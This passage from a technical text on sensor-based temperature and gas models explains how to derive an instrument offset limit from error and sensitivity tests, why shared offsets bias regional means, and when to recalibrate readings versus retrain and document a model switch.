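These test results can be used to set a limit on instrument offset. Suppose a temperature model has to keep its typical error below 0.5 °C. Its error on withheld thermometers is 0.3 °C, and injecting an offset of 0.3 °C moves its output by 0.24 °C, a sensitivity of 0.8. An offset can then add at most √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 °C of error, so the instrument offset must stay below 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 °C. If the reference check has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C, a cautious team would act at a measured offset of 0.3 °C, two standard uncertainties below the limit. A sensor that starts with no offset and drifts by 0.1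 °C a year reaches that point after three years.

This limit applies only to single predictions. In a regional mean of thousands of predictions, a shared instrument offset of 0.3 °C leaves a bias of 0.24 °C, which may be larger than the change of interest. Each limit should therefore be stated with its intended use and the instrument types, processing versions and range of conditions covered by the tests.

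Reaching a limit is a reason to correct the readings before retraining the model, because a model retrained on drifted readings becomes inaccurate once a technician adjusts the instrument. Retraining makes more sense when a new type of instrument arrives, when gas sensors change their relative sensitivities, or when the model fails under conditions missing from its training data. Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues recommend seasonal retraining for their carbon monoxide sensor, and each retraining requires a reference sensor at the same site.

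A retrained model is also a new admissible realisation in Žliobaitė's sense. Before switching, the team should run the old and new models on the same stored readings and plot the difference against the measured quantity. If the new model's output is 0.3 °C lower on hot days, hot-day temperatures in the record will drop by that amount from the date of the switch, even if the weather and the thermometer haven't changed. The team should record the date of the switch and the measured difference in the same table as the instrument's calibrations.
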